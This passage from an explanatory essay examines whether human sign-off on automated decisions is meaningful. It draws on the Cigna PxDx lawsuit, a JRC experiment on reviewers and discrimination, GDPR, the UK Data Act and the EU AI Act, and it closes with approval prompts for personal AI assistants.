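
The court had to assume at that stage that the patients' account was true, so it has not found that Cigna's doctors merely pushed a button. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information.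 By this account, the doctors worked from what came with the claim, and Cigna doesn't say how long they took.

By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) would set an October 29 deadline for the patients' request to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the last briefs on it would be due in March 2027. The schedule then in force set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

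### Reviewers who often disagree

Polish clerks almost never overruled the computer. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, professionals often disagreed with an AI but were still not good at stopping discrimination.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first had 528 people do timed sums and decide how much borrowed money to return. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would make a good employee or borrower. The "generic" model used gender and nationality and favored men and Germans, while the "fair" model used neither characteristic. The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair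 model and a third had the generic one. Participants earned more if they chose applicants who performed well.

The researchers told people which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. People followed both versions at about the same low rate. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

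Without AI, participants tended to favor women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women. Participants' own preferences affected their choices about as much with AI as without it.

These reviewers refused plenty of good recommendations but were no more likely to refuse biased ones. An employer that measured oversight by counting overrides would have rated them highly. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's in-house policy research group, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment doesn't show that oversight led to more discrimination than the AI would have produced alone, since no group left the decision to the AI. People followed the generic AI so loosely that they probably weakened the effect of its bias.

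The researchers also held interviews and workshops with 13 participants. These professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when the guidelines conflicted with their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer advice on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Reviewers in ordinary jobs have more at stake than the few euros in this study, so their employer's wishes may influence them even more.

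### Does a human signature make a bad system acceptable?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green argues that the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore give a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting a faulty or controversial algorithm by saying that a human makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, a low-level operator gets the blame instead of the agency or the company that sold the system.

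Green would move the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process. In Poland, the audit office, a digital rights group and the human rights commissioner provided some of this scrutiny, but only after the system had started classifying people.

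Defenders of human decision-makers can argue that even a weak reviewer gives the affected person someone to appeal to and gives a court someone to hold responsible. The Cigna case partly supports them, because both of the patients' surviving claims depend on a requirement that a doctor make the decision, one in the insurance plans and the other in state law.

But appeal and sign-off are separate protections. In Poland, a clerk approved every profile, but people had no right to challenge the result. An agency could instead let software openly make the first decision and have people hear appeals. For simple, low-stakes decisions, that may protect people better than a signature that falsely implies someone reviewed the case. Many mistakes would still go uncorrected if as few people appealed as Cigna expected. The EDPS points out that people may not even know an automated system was involved.

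Green's argument is strongest against policies that assume oversight works without testing it, and weaker against a reviewer with a manageable caseload and a measured rate of catching errors. His own proposal would require an agency to show that its reviewers meet those conditions.

### Legal tests of meaningful involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorized by law. Where a contract or consent is the basis, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

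The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a company could add a person who approves everything. Guidance that EU data protection authorities revised in 2018 closes it, at least on paper, by requiring human oversight to be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

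In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. This makes it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by leaving final approval to someone else.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, and ministers can add detail through regulations. The Act doesn't specify how much time or information a reviewer needs. It also relaxes the underlying rule by letting organizations automate most decisions that significantly affect people, provided they tell those people and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits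 remain for sensitive data such as health records.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Organizations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

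The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether awareness is enough, because a system's design and the setting where people use it also cause the bias. The Polish clerks' problem supports their doubt, since knowing about automation bias would not have given the clerks more time or made their supervisors more forgiving.

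The AI Act originally set these rules to apply from August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems and from August 2, 2027 for AI in products that already had their own safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest.

A reviewer can rubber-stamp the output of a lookup table as easily as that of a language model, but the AI Act isn't meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people, which is how Cigna describes PxDx. The GDPR test can cover such software because Article 22 applies to automated processing of any kind, including a simple comparison of codes.

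Together, the laws and the cases suggest six conditions for meaningful review:

- The reviewer can see the evidence behind a proposal, including whatever might show that it is wrong.
- There is time to read it. Dividing working hours by the number of cases gives a quick upper limit.
- The reviewer has the competence and authority to change the result.
- Refusing is no riskier for the reviewer than approving, and takes little extra work.
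- The affected person knows that software was involved and can appeal to someone who examines the evidence afresh.
- The organization checks whether reviewers catch known errors, and how often they reject good proposals.

The three laws mostly address authority, competence and appeal. They do much less about lack of time and the consequences of refusing, which did the most damage in the two cases. None sets a minimum catch rate.

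### Approving something in your own name

These laws mainly protect people from decisions that organizations make about them. A person who uses an assistant to clear their inbox is both the reviewer and the person affected. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, and the AI Act's duties for organizations that use AI don't apply to private, nonprofessional use. These exemptions spare home users a lot of paperwork, but they also mean nobody has to give them time, training or a second reviewer. The company behind the assistant still has duties under data protection law, but most everyday tasks fall outside the AI Act's high-risk categories, to which Article 14 applies.

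A home user easily meets some of the six conditions. They have full authority and no supervisor, and they often know more about the matter than an official would. They are more likely to lack evidence and time, and they usually have nobody to appeal to after they click "Allow".

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. The person protects the technology's reputation by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disengaged and the pilots misunderstood the situation.

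An approval prompt can put an assistant's user in the same position. Under EU payment law, for example, a bank must generally refund a payment the customer did not authorize, but a payment counts as authorized once the customer consents to it. Someone who hurriedly approves a transfer to the wrong account may therefore be worse off than if the assistant had sent it without asking. The signed mandates in Google's payment protocol would make such consent easier to prove.

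A third party that relied on a user's approval can often reasonably hold the user to it. A shop that receives a properly approved order can't see what the assistant told its customer, and it may already have shipped the goods. The developer can't make the same argument, because its software wrote or displayed the prompt. If the prompt read "Delete 1,340 old newsletters?" and the list included airline tickets, the user agreed only to delete newsletters. The California court's reasoning about Cigna's doctors supports a similar conclusion, though it concerned the wording of an insurance plan and sets no rule for assistants. To show later what they agreed to, the user would need a record of both their click and the prompt as it appeared on their screen.
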